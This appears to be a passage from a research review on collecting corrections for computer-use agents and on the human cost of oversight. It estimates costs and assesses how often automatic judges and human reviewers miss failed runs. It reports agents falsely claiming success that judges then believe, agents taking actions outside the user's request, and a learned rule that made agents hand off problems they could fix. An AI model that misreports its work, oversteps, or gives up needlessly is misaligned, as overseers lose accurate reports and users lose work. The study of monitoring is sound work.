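The enriched set was ten times as large, so that comparison doesn't show that human labels are worth little. A better control used 3,120 complete runs by Claude on the same tasks, and the resulting agent completed 26.2%. Adding the human runs to that kind of data gave 26.9%. The human recordings were evidently most useful for supplying sensible states in which to ask Claude for an action. Claude's own runs could go wrong early and then supply labels on pages that no successful run would visit.

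PC Agent-E therefore reverses DAgger, collecting model labels in a person's states rather than expert labels in the learner's states. This does not directly teach the agent what to do on pages it reaches by mistake. For example, when He and colleagues raised the step limit from 30 to 50, the agent's success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, because it sometimes continued after finishing and undid its own work. People stop recording when a task is done, so the demonstrations contained no examples of what to do after that.

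For a team with a capable teacher model and little human time, this is still a strong alternative. It needs no failed runs, no live environment and nobody to trace errors. However, it depends on how well the teacher model already handles the tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter student improved only from 5.0% to 6.4%. A team could also combine the two approaches by having a model propose alternatives to each human correction, but He and colleagues enriched only successful demonstrations.

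### Learning from failed runs without people

The other way to save human labels is to have models do all the labeling. Bu and colleagues produced their recovery data this way, starting from repeated attempts at 20,000 desktop tasks.

In the successful runs, the software looks for fragile steps, where a critic model rates many of the agent's possible next actions as wrong. It restarts the agent from those steps to find new kinds of failure. In the failed runs, another model compares neighbouring attempts to locate the error and write advice. An agent then continues from the faulty state with this advice, and critic models remove the incorrect steps before training.

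The process produced about 800,000 training examples, and the larger of two agents trained on them completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks. Models replaced people in filtering the examples, annotating them and teaching the agents. When checked, the three kinds of judging model agreed with human judgements about 90% of the time, but any consistent mistakes they make will enter the training set.

*AgentHER* (2026) describes a cheaper method that rewrites the goal of a failed run, as vivo's team sometimes does. If the shopping agent bought size 43 instead of 42, the run becomes a successful example of buying size 43. Two judging models must both be confident that the run achieves the new goal. This method produces a valid example without any new actions, but it can't teach the agent an action that it never takes, such as sorting by price when it always ignores the sorting menu.

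In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), a teacher model instead reads the failed run and writes new training examples for the missing skill. The teacher is instructed to give a general procedure, including how to recover from actions that don't work, and not to copy the answer to the original task. The quality of these examples depends on whether the teacher has correctly diagnosed the failure.

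*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) examines agents that turn their failures into stored memories, skills or changes to their surrounding software. In one case, an agent's explanation of a failure led to a rule to stop troubleshooting and pass the problem on after three unsuccessful explanations. Later agents followed the rule even when they could have fixed the problem. These agents didn't retrain on their failures, but a wrong diagnosis could do similar damage if it were used as training data.

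In *Learning from Failure* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model diagnoses failed runs and writes changes to the agent's code, and people briefly check the changes. This raised the success rate of OpenCUA-72B on OSWorld from 42.3% to 48.9% without any training. One approved change can affect every later run, so a few minutes of checking may improve the agent more than the same time spent correcting single steps, as long as the person notices when the diagnosis is wrong.

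## How much human time the method saves

The oversight load of error-driven collection is the total human time spent watching runs, finding errors and correcting them. No experiment on software agents has compared the method with an alternative given equal human time, so the best estimate of the savings comes from a simple model of how much human time the method takes and from studies that timed parts of the work.

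### A cost model

Suppose a run has $n$ steps, of which $k$ are wrong. A person needs $t_{\text{label}}$ to supply the right action for one step, $t_{\text{watch}}$ to watch the agent take one step, $t_{\text{switch}}$ to turn from watching to acting, and $t_{\text{find}}$ to locate the error in a recording. The human time per run is then

$$T_{\text{full}} = n\,t_{\text{label}}$$

$$T_{\text{live}} = n\,t_{\text{watch}} + k\,(t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{label}})$$

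$$T_{\text{replay}} = \phi\,(t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{label}})$$

for labelling every step, correcting the agent live, and correcting one error in each failed run afterwards. The symbol $\phi$ is the share of runs that the gate flags.

Suppose a run has 20 steps, and an annotator needs 15 seconds to label a step, 3 to watch one, and 10 to switch from watching to labelling. Labelling the whole run takes 300 seconds. Watching it live and correcting one error takes 85 seconds, 60 of them spent watching. Replaying the run later at the same speed and correcting the error also takes 85 seconds. But if the gate flags only 10% of runs as failed, annotators replay only those, and the average across all runs is about 8.5 seconds.

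Replay takes 85 seconds of human time for a run with an error, but an average of 8.5 seconds per run when most runs are sound. A fair comparison uses the same ten runs for every method, with a single error in one of them. Full labelling then takes 3,000 seconds, live correction 625 and replay 85, and all three produce the same correction. Replay is so much faster because the gate has already checked the runs for errors, so a person doesn't have to watch them. The estimate assumes that the gate made no mistakes.

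The model also leaves out how much each label teaches the agent. A correction takes 85 seconds, as long as demonstrating five or six steps. If those steps would improve the agent more than the correction does, the method wastes the developer's time overall, even though it saves time on each run.

### When the agent makes too many mistakes

Live correction takes less time than full labelling as long as

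$$\frac{k}{n} < \frac{t_{\text{label}} - t_{\text{watch}}}{t_{\text{label}} + t_{\text{switch}}}$$

With the assumed values, the right-hand side is 12/25, so the two methods break even when the agent makes errors on 48% of steps. If it makes 12 errors in 20 steps, live correction takes 60 seconds of watching and 300 seconds of switching and labelling. The total is 360 seconds, a minute more than labelling all 20 steps would take.

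This assumes every error needs its own switch. If all 12 errors came in a row and the annotator stayed in control throughout, one switch would be enough and the total would be at most 250 seconds. LazyDAgger's longer takeovers also save time by reducing the number of switches.

Small agents can have error rates above 48%. In *ComputerSD*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt 222 desktop tasks eight times each. This produced 1,776 runs with 34,188 steps, or about 19 per run. A stronger model, Kimi K3, then judged every step and marked 59.9% incorrect, or 11 to 12 per run.

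That figure overstates the number of corrections a person would need to make. Kimi K3 had instructions to be strict and to reject any action that repeated an earlier one or had no effect. The agent still completed the task in 43.4% of the runs, so many of the rejected steps did not stop it from succeeding. An annotator who corrected the agent live would also prevent some later errors, because the agent would never reach the dead ends where it made them.

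Even so, the result suggests that a developer should start a weak agent on full demonstrations and switch to corrections once its error rate is well below the break-even point. Error-driven collection saves time mainly by letting people skip the steps the agent gets right, and there are few of these when the agent gets most steps wrong. The robot experiments with ThriftyDAgger and intervention-weighted regression followed this order.

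### How much of the work people did

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, measured how a person and an agent divided the work on web tasks. CowPilot is a browser extension that shows each of the agent's proposed actions for up to five seconds, then performs it unless the person objects. The person can take over at any time and hand control back later. Three of the researchers did 27 tasks from the WebArena web benchmark with each of two models and also alone.

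The last column of the table is an estimate. It is calculated from the measured numbers of steps and interventions, assuming 15 seconds per human step, 3 seconds per agent step and 10 seconds per intervention.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent steps | Human steps | Interventions | Estimated human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 | 43 s |
| Person and Llama 8B | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 | 88 s |
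| Person alone | 89% | none | 9.93 | none | 149 s |

GPT-4o alone completed 48% of the tasks. When people worked with it and performed 15.2% of the steps, they completed twice as many tasks together, slightly more than people did alone. With the much weaker Llama model, people performed almost half the steps and completed fewer tasks than they did without an agent. This supports starting weak agents on demonstrations, although the researchers were testing their own tool and the sample was small.

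*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later covered more people and a wider range of tasks. Twenty people each used CowPilot for ten set tasks and ten of their own choice, which gave 400 runs. On average, they took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they chose.

These shares depend on the person as well as the agent. The researchers found four styles of working. One group of users almost never intervened, while others took over late and finished the task themselves. People also stepped in for reasons other than errors, such as to state a brand preference they hadn't mentioned before the agent chose a different brand. A low human share can therefore mean that the agent was good, that the user was easily satisfied, or that the user wasn't paying close attention.

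### Predicting when people will step in

The researchers then trained models to predict at which steps people would intervene. A tool called PlowPilot used such predictions to decide when to ask the user for help, instead of letting the user confirm every step. Users rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher than CowPilot on average across six questions on topics such as effort, control and speed.

Sixteen people rated PlowPilot, and the researchers compared their ratings with those that the original group of 20 had given CowPilot earlier. Four of the 16 came from that original group, and the other 12 had used neither tool. The researchers did not assign people to the tools at random, so differences between the groups, or the four returning users' extra practice, could explain part of the gain.

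The predictions were weak. People had intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test data. The better of the two general models flagged 16 steps, eight of them correctly. Its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as that of a rule that never predicts an intervention. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is relative to untrained versions of the same models, which were right at only 24% and 18% of steps.

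Users may have liked PlowPilot mainly because it interrupted them less. They rated it 5.75 out of 7 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions. For making them faster, they rated it 5.25, compared with 4.05 for CowPilot. Such ratings matter for a product, but a gate that catches eight of 37 interventions would miss most of the corrections to be collected.

The people in both studies were using an agent to get a task done. Participants in the second study earned $0.50 per task, but they were not professional annotators producing training data. An annotator has to correct the agent even when the result would be good enough for a user, and may work faster after a few hundred runs.

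### Watching can take almost as long as acting

The 2026 study also provides a check on the assumed times. On the set tasks, people spent 23.9 seconds on 1.6 steps, or about 15 seconds per step, which matches the assumption. The agent spent 93.1 seconds on 7.1 steps, so someone who watches it the whole time spends about 13 seconds per step rather than the assumed 3.

At that speed, live correction of a 20-step run with one error takes 285 seconds, only 15 less than labelling everything. With two errors it takes 310 seconds, 10 more than labelling everything. In the CowPilot experiment, the estimate would rise from 43 seconds to 107 for a person with GPT-4o and from 88 to 136 for a person with Llama, while a person working alone would still need 149.

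The labelling time is uncertain because Huq and colleagues report 1,476 human steps in total, but their averages per task add up to only about 500. If the larger number is right, a human step took about 5 seconds. The researchers may have counted raw clicks and key presses for one figure and merged actions for the other.

Other datasets provide a check. According to Wang and colleagues, people recorded about ten tasks per hour for OpenCUA, with 18.6 steps per task, or about 19 seconds per step. The three-minute recordings that He and colleagues collected for PC Agent-E averaged between eight and nine steps, or about 21 seconds per step. These figures probably include some time spent choosing a task, reading the instructions and discarding bad recordings.

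The table shows how the break-even point moves when one of the assumed times changes.

| Changed assumption | Break-even error rate | Errors in a 20-step run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 9.6 |
| Labelling a step takes 20 seconds | 57% | 11.3 |
| Labelling a step takes 6 seconds | 19% | 3.8 |
| Switching takes 60 seconds | 16% | 3.2 |
| Watching a step takes 13 seconds | 8% | 1.6 |

The time spent watching the agent affects the savings most, because the annotator watches every step. A faster agent would shorten it, and so would replaying a recording, which removes the wait while the model computes its next action.

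Speed alone won't help with coding agents, whose steps are mostly text. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites a report from the AI company Anthropic that one request to its coding agent leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. At a typical reading speed of 238 words per minute, reading everything would take more than 13 minutes, or about 67 seconds per action. Developers skim instead, which makes it easier to miss an error.

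### What demonstrations cost

OpenCUA is also one of the few datasets with a published price. Wang and colleagues spent about $20,000 over six months to annotate roughly 22,000 tasks, or about 90 cents per task and 5 cents per step. Having a model write the reasoning for each action added about 60 cents per task, bringing the total to about $32,000. At the same rate of pay, roughly $9 an hour, an 85-second correction would cost 21 cents. Ordinary demonstrations can already be cheap, which leaves a developer less money to save by replacing them with corrections.

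Demonstrations can also take far longer. *UI-Vision* (2025), a benchmark of desktop software, reports that a team of 70 annotators, reviewers and managers needed 60 to 90 minutes per task. This covered writing the task, performing it, refining the recording and checking its quality. The runs in *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test set for models that judge long desktop runs, took the most time. Its 850 runs have a median of 121 steps. According to the company that supplied them, each took 4 hours to design and record, and 7.15 hours including reviews.

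Very little of that time went into performing the tasks. The screen recordings add up to 166 hours, or about 12 minutes per run and 6 seconds per step. If the recordings cover all 850 runs, performing the tasks took about 5% of the four hours. Much of the rest probably went into designing the tasks, which came in pairs with only slight differences between the two. The whole project took 6,077 hours, against an estimate of 1,960. The paper attributes the overrun to extra rounds of review, but designing and recording alone took 3,400 hours, which is already more than the estimate.

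Error-driven collection reduces the time people spend performing tasks, but the agent still needs tasks to attempt, and may need more of them. If an agent fails at one task in ten, a developer must supply ten tasks for every failure. If a person spends a minute writing each one, that adds 600 seconds of writing to each 85-second correction. The saving therefore depends on a source of tasks that takes little human time, such as the failed runs that Xiaomi collects from users' phones, tasks written by a model, or repeated attempts at the same task from different starting states.

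### What it costs to find an error

The model's least realistic assumption is that an annotator can find an error in 60 seconds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) timed 12 employees of a large technology company as they checked finished runs by a web agent. The participants saw the agent's actions, explanations and screenshots, and judged whether its final answer was correct. With the agent's standard display, they took 233 seconds on average and were right 73% of the time.

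Participants took 271 seconds when they correctly rejected a wrong answer. An improved display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, reduced this to 230 seconds. Participants didn't have to name the faulty step, and a timer turned red after five minutes, so a full diagnosis would probably take longer.

Two datasets of failed runs give times for the full diagnosis. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to find the decisive error, their equivalent of the first key error, in 184 logs from systems in which several agents work together. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or a combined 27.5 minutes per log. This includes discussing uncertain cases, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's labels, and checking one another's work. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators spent 30 minutes on each research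 run and 40 on each programming run, followed by four rounds of verification at 20 minutes each. They marked every error, so finding only the first one should take less time.

*MAADBench* (2026) estimates that this work costs about $9.20 for one of Zhang and colleagues' logs and $38 for a *TRAIL* run, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. It describes the 27.5 minutes as the time per annotator, but the original figures show it is the total for all annotators. One of OpenCUA's six-minute demonstrations would cost $2 at the same wage, so finding the error in one of Zhang and colleagues' logs took as much human time as recording between four and five complete demonstrations.

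Replay can still save time, because only failed runs need a diagnosis. If each failed run contains one error, replay takes less time than live correction as long as

$$\phi\,t_{\text{find}} < n\,t_{\text{watch}}$$

If 10% of runs fail and watching a step takes 3 seconds, replay takes less human time than live correction when a person can find the error in less than ten minutes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured 271 seconds to find the error, which would bring replay to about 30 seconds per run, compared with 62.5 for live correction. Zhang and colleagues measured 27.5 minutes, which would bring replay to an average of 168 seconds per run. If watching a step takes 13 seconds, the limit rises to 43 minutes, and replay takes less time with either measurement.

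These savings depend on an automatic gate to find the failures. If a person has to check every run, checking takes 233 seconds per run, not much less than the 300 seconds needed to label one. At $20 an hour, that check costs about $1.29. A model can do it for less. In *AgentHorizon*, a judge based on GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents per run, even though those runs were about six times as long as the one in the example.

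### Supervising several agents at once

A developer can also reduce the human time spent on each agent by having one person supervise several, looking at one while the others compute their next actions. If the agents take 13 seconds per step and the person needs 3 seconds to look at each step, one person could in theory keep up with four agents.

But switching to another agent also takes time. If each switch takes 10 seconds, checking every step as it happens takes 13 seconds per step and saves no time. Checking five steps at once takes 25 seconds, or 5 per step, which raises the break-even error rate from 8% to 40%. One person could then handle between two and three agents. But the agent may be four steps past an error before anyone sees it, so the software needs a way to roll back.

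The available measurements are for software developers. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, eight of whom usually ran three. All 14 described the extra work of coordinating and monitoring their agents. One said the brain gets "fried quickly" when a developer runs a separate agent on each of several features.

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which works out which tasks can run side by side, records what each agent has done and highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen other developers used it for one set of six small programming tasks and worked without it on another. Half used the tool first, and all of them had 20 minutes for each set.

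| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they felt comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Developers who finished all six tasks | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Before the experiment, 14 of the 16 participants had said that switching between agents was mentally taxing, and 11 had said that they missed changes in an agent's status. With the tool, they reported switching less and needing less effort to keep track of the agents, but they did not feel significantly more in control or significantly more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

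Redirecting the agent is the part that matters for collecting corrections. The experiment also left out much of the checking, because the developers did not have to review the agents' code. An annotator would have to judge individual steps, so three or four agents at once is probably optimistic for annotation. A gate that calls the annotator only when an agent needs help would let one person supervise more agents, as ThriftyDAgger's gate did for people supervising three robots. But people also find it harder to stay attentive when errors are rare.

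## Failures that go unflagged

No gate finds every failure, and a missed one leaves a fault in the agent that later rounds of collection may never reach.

### A thousand runs

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and 100 of them fail. The gate correctly flags 80 of the failures and mistakenly flags 45 of the 900 successful runs. People therefore review 125 runs, and 20 failures go unflagged.

The 80 failures that the gate caught ended on an obviously wrong page. The other 20 ended on an ordinary confirmation page, with the wrong shoe size in the order. If retraining removes nine tenths of the wrong-page failures and none of the wrong-size ones, 28 failures remain in the next 1,000 runs. The gate catches eight of them and misses the other 20, or 71%. The developer sees failures drop from 80 to 8, but they actually dropped from 100 to 28. Another round with the same effect would leave about 21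 failures, and the gate would catch one of them.

The result is much better if the corrections also fix failures that nobody saw. If retraining removes nine tenths of the wrong-size failures too, ten failures remain. The gate reports eight and misses two, so the missed share stays at 20%. In general, the missed share after retraining is

$$m' = \frac{m\,(1-r_m)}{m\,(1-r_m) + (1-m)(1-r_c)}$$

where $m$ is the missed share before retraining, and $r_c$ and $r_m$ are the fractions of caught and missed failures that retraining removes. If corrections work half as well on the missed failures as on the caught ones, so that $r_m$ is 0.45, the missed share rises to 58%.

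Which case is more realistic depends on why the gate misses failures. If it overlooks one wrong-size order in five at random, corrections from the four it catches will help with the fifth. But no correction will address wrong sizes if the gate never checks them. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 model judges on 1,019 human-labelled runs and found signs of both random and systematic misses. When the same judge, with some randomness in its output, assessed the same runs again, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed. But the best judges mostly failed on the same difficult runs, which suggests that many misses are systematic.

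### How a failure gets past the gate

A referee can systematically miss failures when it shares training data with the agent. Li and colleagues trained UINav's referee and agent on the same demonstrations. If every shop in those demonstrations keeps the chosen size, neither model was trained on a shop that resets it, so the referee won't flag the omission when the agent doesn't check the size again.

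A judging model trained separately from the agent can still repeat the agent's mistake if it believes the agent's account of the run. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes an agent that repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In the OSReward tests, removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. Removing the text also made the judges 7.2 percentage points less accurate, so hiding it does not solve the problem.

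Overall accuracy can hide the problem, as it may for UINav's referee. The gate in the example correctly classifies about 935 of the first 1,000 runs. After retraining, if it still raises false alarms on 5% of sound runs, it correctly classifies about 931 in 1,000, even though it now catches 29% of failures instead of 80%. A gate that flagged nothing would correctly classify about 972 of those 1,000.

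A run can also reach the right result despite a harmful step. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for judges, includes bad actions from successful runs because the outcome doesn't show whether each step was right. In 59 of 439 successful OSReward runs, annotators found minor actions outside the user's request, though the effects were negligible or the agent had undone them by the end. Judges are poor at spotting such actions. When Lù and colleagues asked a judge based on GPT-4o mini to flag side effects, only about 7% of the runs it flagged had any. It also missed between 24% and 68% of the real cases, depending on what it could see of the page.

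Missed failures do more damage if the developer assumes that unflagged runs succeeded and trains on them. In the example, only 20 of the 875 unflagged runs (2.3%) are failures, but all 20 contain the same mistake, ordering the wrong size. If 40 of the unflagged runs involve choosing a size, half of the agent's training examples for that choice are wrong. Retraining could then make wrong-size orders more common.

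### Error rates of automatic judges

The table separates two error rates. The missed-failure rate is the share of failed runs that a judge passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it rejects.

The results come from OSReward and two other studies. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares its Universal Verifier with two older judges on two sets of web runs. The Universal Verifier writes a checklist for each task and finds the screenshots relevant to each item. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that can inspect files, databases and settings after a run, and that can leave a run undecided. The *VeriCUA* figures count undecided runs as failures.

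| Judge | Test runs | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSReward | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OSReward | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | OSReward | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | OSReward | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| Universal Verifier | Two web sets | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |
| WebJudge | Two web sets | 22% and 40% | 33% and 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | Two web sets | 45% and 60% | 24% and 12% |
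| Ordinary model judge | OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| VeriCUA | OSWorld | 13.9% | 28.7% |

Many of the judges that miss few failures are simply stricter. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge, the share of failures it missed on their first set fell from 45% to 10%, but its false alarm rate rose from 24% to 44%. Moving the original judge's threshold would have largely the same effect.

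A stricter verifier can be worth the extra review. With the Universal Verifier's error rates on the first set, one of the 100 failures in the example would go unflagged, instead of 20. But people would have to review 387 runs instead of 125, and about three quarters of the 387 would be sound.

Most judges err more often by passing failed runs than by rejecting successful ones. Across the OSReward judges, wrongly passed runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and two thirds of all errors came from passing incomplete tasks. The judges did much worse on a set of 284 difficult runs, most of which human annotators had disagreed about. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 30.3% of the failures in this set, and GPT-4o missed 82.8%. In a separate test on OSWorld, eight judges together missed 20% of failures in runs of 16 steps or fewer and 37% in longer runs.

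In AgentRewardBench, which has 1,302 runs labelled by experts, none of the 12 judges exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. This share is different from the missed-failure rate, and it depends heavily on the agent. In the worked example, only 2.3% of the runs that the gate passes are failures. If the same gate checked an agent that failed 70% of its tasks, it would pass 285 sound runs and 140 failed ones, so 33% of the passed runs would be failures. The agents that Lù and colleagues tested were weak, with success rates between 0% and 55% on the three benchmarks for which they give a breakdown. Training on unflagged runs is therefore riskiest when the agent is weak.

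### When the program check is wrong

Programs that check the final state make errors, as model judges do. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 23 of these verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of the 23 runs, the agent had completed the task but the check rejected its answer. In the other seven, the task itself was broken; for example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery.

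Two models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on. The error rate varied widely by benchmark. The auditors found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks database records, but five in 23 runs from WebArena, which often compares the agent's answer with fixed text.

This audit included only runs that had already received a failing score, so it can measure false alarms but not misses. Its 15.3% is a share of flagged runs, so the comparable figure in the worked example is 36% (45 of 125), not the 5% of sound runs that the gate rejects.

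*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) also looked for false alarms. Human reviewers found 47 successful runs that the benchmark had marked as failures. Correcting them raised the success rates of four versions of a GPT-5.5 agent by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

Evidence on how often automatic checks pass failed runs is mixed. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), people checked every run that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had passed and found no failures. Among the runs the scripts had rejected, two annotators found 37 and 35 successful ones, respectively. In AgentRewardBench, experts judged that 16.2% of the runs that the benchmarks' own rules had passed were failures.

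*Veritas* (2026) tested the checks by feeding them right and wrong results. In 27 of 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the check accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. In the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, 33 of 146 checks rejected an agent that did nothing, yet accepted one that nearly got the task right. Overall, the checks were more often too lenient than too strict. Even if a carefully built wrong answer can fool a check, the check may still judge every ordinary run correctly, which could explain why *Agentic Reward Modeling* found no wrong passes. But near-misses, such as the right shoes in the wrong size, are the kind of error a fairly good agent makes.

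### What human reviewers miss

All of these error rates depend on human judgement, which is fallible. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study judged only 73% of runs correctly with the standard display. Three annotators labelled each of 1,128 runs for OSReward, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and judged eight of them failures, though stricter rules may explain part of the difference.

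Rosset and colleagues also measured what reviewers overlook. At least two people judged each of 106 web runs, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. They changed 34 verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. Some reviewers may have deferred to the software, but one gave specific examples of errors they had missed. In one, an agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche set all the right filters, which made its result look trustworthy, but picked a car that wasn't the cheapest on the page. The reviewer said they had become more cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

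People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an artificial airport baggage screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer in mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also affects radiologists and airport security officers, so training does not remove it. The effect does not require extremely rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained observers when at most 10% of images contained a target.

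Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in criterion, in which people demand more evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. If lapses of attention are the main cause, shorter sessions might help annotators more than extra practice at recognising errors.

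None of these experiments used recordings of software agents. Judging an agent's run takes reading and reasoning as well as looking, so the size of the effect could be quite different. It may also differ between replay and live override. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes signals that appear briefly from images that stay on the screen until the viewer moves on. Watching an agent live is closer to the first case, while a reviewer of a recording can go back.

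If the effect carries over, it will grow as the agent improves. In the first round of the example, 80 of the 125 flagged runs are failures, so reviewers have good reason to check each one carefully. After retraining, the gate flags about 57 runs, and only eight are failures. A reviewer who has just seen six false alarms in a row may dismiss the seventh flag and let a real failure through.

### Audits, planted errors and second gates

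Each remedy for missed failures takes human time. The table estimates that time for the first 1,000 runs of the example, using the 233 seconds per run that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured.

| Work | Runs to check | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the flagged runs | 125 | 8 hours |
| Auditing 50 random unflagged runs | 50 more | 3 hours |
| Auditing 300 random unflagged runs | 300 more | 19 hours |
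| Planting 26 known failures in the larger audit | 26 more | 2 hours |
| Adding a second, fully independent gate | 59 more | 4 hours |

A random audit is the only one of these remedies that can reveal a kind of failure nobody has thought of, even if every automatic gate misses it. If a share $p$ of the unflagged runs are failures, the chance that $n$ random runs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

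$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

With $p = 0.01$, $n$ is about 300. A developer who checks 300 unflagged runs and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all unflagged runs failed. The retrained agent has about 943 unflagged runs, so these could still include nine failures, more than the eight that the gate reports.

In the first round, where 2.3% of the unflagged runs are failures, an audit of 300 unflagged runs would include about seven failures. An audit of 50 would include one on average, but would have about a 30% chance of including none. The developer needs a new audit after retraining, because the old one covered only the previous version of the agent.

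This assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they miss 30% of failures, finding none in 300 runs shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.4%. False alarms are a bigger problem. Reviewers who wrongly reject 27% of sound runs would report about 79 false failures along with the handful of real ones. A useful audit therefore needs more careful reviewing. The labels for OSReward took about 800 hours, or roughly 14 minutes each, including second reviews of difficult runs. At that rate, an audit of 300 runs would take 71 hours, about nine times as long as the quick review of the flagged runs.

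The developer can test reviewers by mixing in runs that are known to have failed and counting how many they catch. This also makes failures less rare among the runs they review. Such runs are easy to make: if an agent correctly bought shoes in size 42, changing the instruction to size 43 turns the recording into a failure. The developer can also run these recordings through an automatic gate to measure how often it catches that mistake, without taking any reviewer's time. But people can plant only the errors they already know about, so a high catch rate may not carry over to other kinds of error.

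Evidence that planting errors keeps people alert is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* supports the idea, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting did not improve detection over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. The number of planted errors also matters. The 26 in the table would raise the share of failures in the audit to about 10%, which is still rare by the standards of those experiments. Raising it to 50% would take about 286 planted runs and another 19 hours.

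A second gate helps if it misses different failures from the first. If two gates each miss 20% of failures independently, both miss 4%, so four of 100 failures pass instead of 20. Sending people every run that either gate flags would also nearly double the false alarms, from 45 to 88. If both gates miss the same 20 failures, the second adds work without catching any more failures.

Having another model judge the same recording is a poor second check. In the OSReward tests, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. For 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, so flagging every run that any judge rejected would catch nearly all failures. But if the pool included GPT-5.2, this rule would also flag at least 27% of successful runs. *CUARewardBench* required several prompts and models to all agree, and 10.2%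 of the runs that passed were still failures. When the same method judged single steps, 18.3% of the steps it passed were wrong.

Gates are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. A screenshot can show an edited document, but only the file shows whether the agent saved it. VeriCUA can check both, and it missed half as many failures as an ordinary judge built on the same model, on OSWorld and on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld. It left 22% of the OSWorld runs and 18% of the AndroidWorld runs undecided. Sending those to people would add about 200 reviews, or 13 hours of work, per 1,000 runs. VeriCUA needs access to the computer or phone after the run to read saved files, so this check doesn't work on old recordings. For a shoe order, the developer could compare the size in the shop's order record with the size in the instruction, which takes no reviewer's time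 once someone has written the check.
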